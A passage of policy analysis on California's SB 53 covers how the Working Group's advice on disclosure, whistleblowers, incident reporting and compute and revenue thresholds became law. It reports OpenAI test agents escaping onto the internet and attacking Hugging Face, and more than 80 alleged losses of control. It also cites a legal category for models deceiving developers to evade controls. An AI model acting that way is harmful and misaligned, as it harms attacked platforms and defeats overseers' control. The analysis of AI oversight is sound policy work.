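On the day the draft came out, Encode (2025), a youth-led advocacy group, praised it and noted that its recommendations on outside auditing and whistleblowers included key provisions of SB 1047. SB 53 took up the whistleblower recommendations much more fully than the auditing ones. The table compares the Working Group's advice with the law, as summarized in LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

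| Working Group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices | Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year |
| Disclose testing before release | Developers must publish a summary of the features and risks of each new or substantially modified model |
| Disclose data sources and downstream impact | Not among the main duties LawAI lists |
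| Encourage third-party evaluation | Not among the main duties LawAI lists; evaluators get no protection from retaliation |
| Create a safe harbor for researchers | Not among the provisions LawAI lists |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees but not contractors |
| Set up adverse event reporting | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

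SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the plans they publish and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. These rules partly answer the complaint that disclosure has no consequences. But a company that must follow a plan it wrote itself has a reason to promise little, much as Bullock and Arnold had warned about company policies.

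Any employee can now report a violation of SB 53 with legal protection. Employees who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law are protected only if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI considers it unclear who belongs to this group, which could be a small safety team or a large part of the company. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on what they reported, and brief the board every quarter.

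Excluding contractors is a serious gap, because AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous flaws in models. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, which is trivial for a company with annual revenue above $500 million, although an employee can also sue for damages.

Some of these limits came from late amendments that narrowed who was eligible for protection, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In an earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying.

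The report has influenced other proposals too. In February 2026 the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), cited it to support a bill for people who report privacy violations, and argued that protection from retaliation "does little to motivate whistleblowers to take the first step". New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

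### The law in 2026

The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

A larger problem emerged in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener considers the omission a mistake.

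The likely reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. LawAI lists four kinds:

- Loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
- Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights, if it leads to injury or loss of property.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
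- A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

A hack that injures nobody can easily fall outside all of these. Reporting systems in other industries often also collect near misses, whereas SB 53 mostly requires reports only after somebody has been hurt. The Working Group had advised starting with a narrow definition, and the Hugging Face attack shows what an overly narrow one can miss.

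In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Chen, 2026).

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. That does not quite rule out a role for SB 53, because the unfair competition law also lets the state sue over violations of other statutes.

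The allegations concern the same matters as the Working Group's advice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests and failed to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give details of all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying that its subpoenas produced "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If SB 53 had required developers to report near misses, the state might have learned of many of these incidents without a subpoena.

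## Which developers a law should cover

Writing safety plans and reporting incidents takes staff and money. If SB 53 applied to everyone who trains an AI model, students and two-person startups would have to comply, and the state would receive far more paperwork than it could read. A law therefore needs a threshold for which developers it covers. US banking law, for example, sets one by size. As Bommasani and colleagues note, banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

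Choosing what a threshold should measure is harder than choosing the number. Every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because risk rises gradually and a model just above the line is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, one of LawAI's submissions on the draft, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) compare this to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66.

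### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible measures into four kinds and give an example of each from another field.

| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | Possible measure for AI | When a developer can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Businesses with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury records | Headcount or revenue | Before training |
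| Cost | Plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on their type, need a permit | Training compute or dollars spent | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model's abilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training |
| Impact in use | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra scrutiny | Number of commercial users | After release |

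By default, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy advises picking the measure that fits the law's aim. A legislature that wants to protect startups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If it wants to prevent misuse, it can use test results to decide which developers to cover, and if it is worried about large-scale disruption, it can use impact.

Bommasani and colleagues add three practical tests for the quantity that determines whether a law covers a developer. The first is when the developer can know the quantity, since a law cannot sensibly demand care in choosing training data from a developer who learns only after release that the law applies. The second is how well anyone can measure it, and the third is whether outsiders can check it. Companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may do nothing, a problem that Bommasani and colleagues illustrate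 with an earlier AI policy in New York.

No measure does well on everything. A model's abilities are the measure closest to what a law on catastrophic risk addresses, but they become known late, and experts disagree on which tests to trust. Impact becomes known even later, and the developer of an open model may never find out how many people use it. Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with danger. Bommasani and colleagues caution against ordinary measures of company size for this reason. Small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did, and a rule based on size could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

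### The argument over training compute

Training compute became the usual measure largely because it does fairly well on the practical tests. Developers can estimate it before training starts, fairly authoritative methods exist for calculating it, and the data center's operator may be able to confirm it. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call it the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, though an imperfect proxy for risk.

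The final California Report lists five weaknesses:

- Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text or video, use vastly different amounts of compute.
- Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so a fixed line goes out of date.
- Compute predicts risk poorly because it ignores how developers distribute a model and how people use it.
- Developers increasingly spend compute on inference, when a model is answering a question, instead of on training.
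- Distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and the use of AI-generated training data make it hard to decide which compute to count.

Efficiency gains can quickly make a compute threshold outdated. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year. In four years, matching a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴, so a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the new model.

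DeepSeek shows how much a compute line can miss. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is there because each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process corrects it. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. So:

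6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate of training compute is a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU AI Act by default treats a model as posing systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded. The estimate is rough and leaves out experiments and the later training that produced R1, but correcting for this is very unlikely to raise it thirtyfold. Yet Bommasani and colleagues named R1 as a frontier model in March 2025.

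This shows that a high compute threshold can miss a model near the frontier. It does not prove that either threshold was in the wrong place, because a capable model may not pose a catastrophic risk. The EU can partly correct for missed models, since its regulator may also consider test results, the number of users and other measures, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model below the threshold.

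### What commenters wanted and what changed

Commenters on the draft agreed that thresholds must change over time, and everyone who discussed compute thresholds acknowledged serious flaws in them. Some still considered compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the Working Group to dismiss them more firmly.

Arnold and Bernardo favored keeping training compute as a first filter. They argued that it is hard to evade and still tracks ability when developers use a lot of compute for inference, because a model with more training compute tends to do better with the same amount of inference. They suggested testing the abilities of the models that the filter catches, since tests are a better guide to risk. Testing would make the rule more accurate for models above the threshold, but it would not find a dangerous model below it.

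Their main request was for a strong recommendation that an agency be able to update which models the law covers. Without one, they expected legislators to leave this power out and the law to soon cover the wrong models. They also took seriously the objection that an agency might use the power to regulate ordinary chatbots. To limit what the agency could change, they proposed regular reviews and a clause stating the law's purpose.

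In the final text, Bommasani and colleagues strengthened their criticism of rules that use training compute alone. They write that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers to examine more closely. They added mentions of distillation, algorithmic efficiency, and how to divide duties between a model's original developer and a company that modifies it, and they put more emphasis on updating the rules.

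Several of these changes match points in LawAI's comments, but the final report does not adopt the detailed advice on how to update a threshold. It also keeps its list of three practical tests, although Arnold and Bernardo had proposed four more considerations, including how closely a measure tracks risk and how hard it is to evade. Critics of compute did not get everything they wanted either, as the report still says that compute may be the best of the cost measures because dollar costs and dataset sizes are hard to compare between developers.

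### The test in SB 53

SB 53 classifies developers by compute and revenue. The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

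The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety plan, apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents. But the law's civil penalty applies only to the large developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), so the state has little means of enforcing the smaller developers' duties.

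The 10²⁶ figure includes compute used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, so a company cannot avoid coverage by stopping just short of the threshold and calling the rest of the work a modification. However, the definition does not mention compute used to generate training data or to train a larger model for distillation, the accounting problem that Bommasani and colleagues describe.

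The bill had a compute threshold but no revenue threshold when MultiState (2025) described it in July in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Committee amendments that month added one of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million, one of several changes made to satisfy opponents.

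Legislators' decision to combine compute and revenue, two measures that the Working Group had warned about, is fairly easy to understand. A company can learn early whether either measure applies to it, which is not true of test results or impact. Compute roughly identifies powerful models, and revenue roughly identifies companies that can afford to comply. The Working Group had itself said that a revenue exemption may be appropriate if the aim is to protect startups.

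Combining compute with revenue addresses one of the warnings about company size. SB 53 does not cover companies that are only trying AI out, such as a bank with billions in revenue that has not trained a frontier model. But the revenue test does not fix the weaknesses of compute as a measure. It only determines whether a covered developer has the heavier or lighter duties, so it cannot bring in a dangerous model that used too little compute. SB 53 therefore uses compute alone to decide which developers it covers, which the Working Group advised against. The law does require large developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their plans. This resembles the closer look that should follow a first filter, but the developers choose those thresholds themselves.

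Revenue is also a poor measure of resources. A startup that has raised billions of dollars but not yet released a product has almost no revenue, so it would have only the lighter duties however powerful its model was.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the Working Group's warning in a letter to legislators, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints. They argued that the law should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The general point is reasonable, but DeepSeek is a poor example. Its V3 model used about a thirtieth of SB 53's compute threshold, so the law would not have covered it even without a revenue test.

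The legislature acknowledged this gap by finding in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple this is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are nearly identical to the Working Group's three tests. The regular reviews, the two tiers of duties and the stated purpose for each definition also resemble what Arnold and Bernardo had proposed. But the department can only recommend changes. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have let the attorney general adjust the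 definition by regulation. Changing the threshold now requires a new law, which may be too slow because the threshold is widely expected to go out of date.

### Whether the report echoes SB 1047

MultiState, which tracks state legislation, was surprised by "how closely [the report's] policy principles echo the final version of SB 1047", a comparison that is about half right.

The report resembles SB 1047 in the information developers would have to provide. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, would have required developers to publish a redacted copy of their safety protocol and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It would also have required outside audits and incident reports, and protected whistleblowers. The Working Group recommends similar measures in less detail, and it would mostly encourage evaluation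 rather than require it.

SB 1047 also regulated developers' conduct, but the report's principles include nothing like its shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, or its penalties. If a model caused death or serious damage, its developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first offense.

SB 1047 also differs greatly from the report on coverage. The bill applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It relied entirely on measures of training resources, which Bommasani and colleagues say lawmakers should not use alone.

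SB 1047 was, however, closer than SB 53 is to the Working Group's advice on updating thresholds. Its final draft let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, a provision Arnold and Bernardo overlook when they write that the draft had no updating beyond an adjustment for inflation. The agency could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, so it still could not have extended the bill to models that cost less than that to train. DeepSeek, for example, put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million.

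### How to tell that a threshold is in the wrong place

Arnold and Bernardo point out that a threshold can cover too much and too little at the same time. If models above the threshold showed no dangerous abilities in independent tests year after year, that would be a reason to raise it. If models well below it did as well as covered models on tests of, for example, troubleshooting virology experiments, or caused serious incidents, compute would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones. A cluster of models just under 10²⁶ operations would also be a warning sign, because it would suggest that developers were designing models to avoid the law.

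California will find it easier to notice that its threshold covers too much than too little. Under SB 53, frontier developers must describe their models above the threshold but are only encouraged to report incidents with their smaller ones. A company that has never trained a frontier model does not have to report anything. To learn whether such companies' models have become dangerous, the Department of Technology will need evidence from outside the reporting system, such as independent researchers' tests of models below the threshold.
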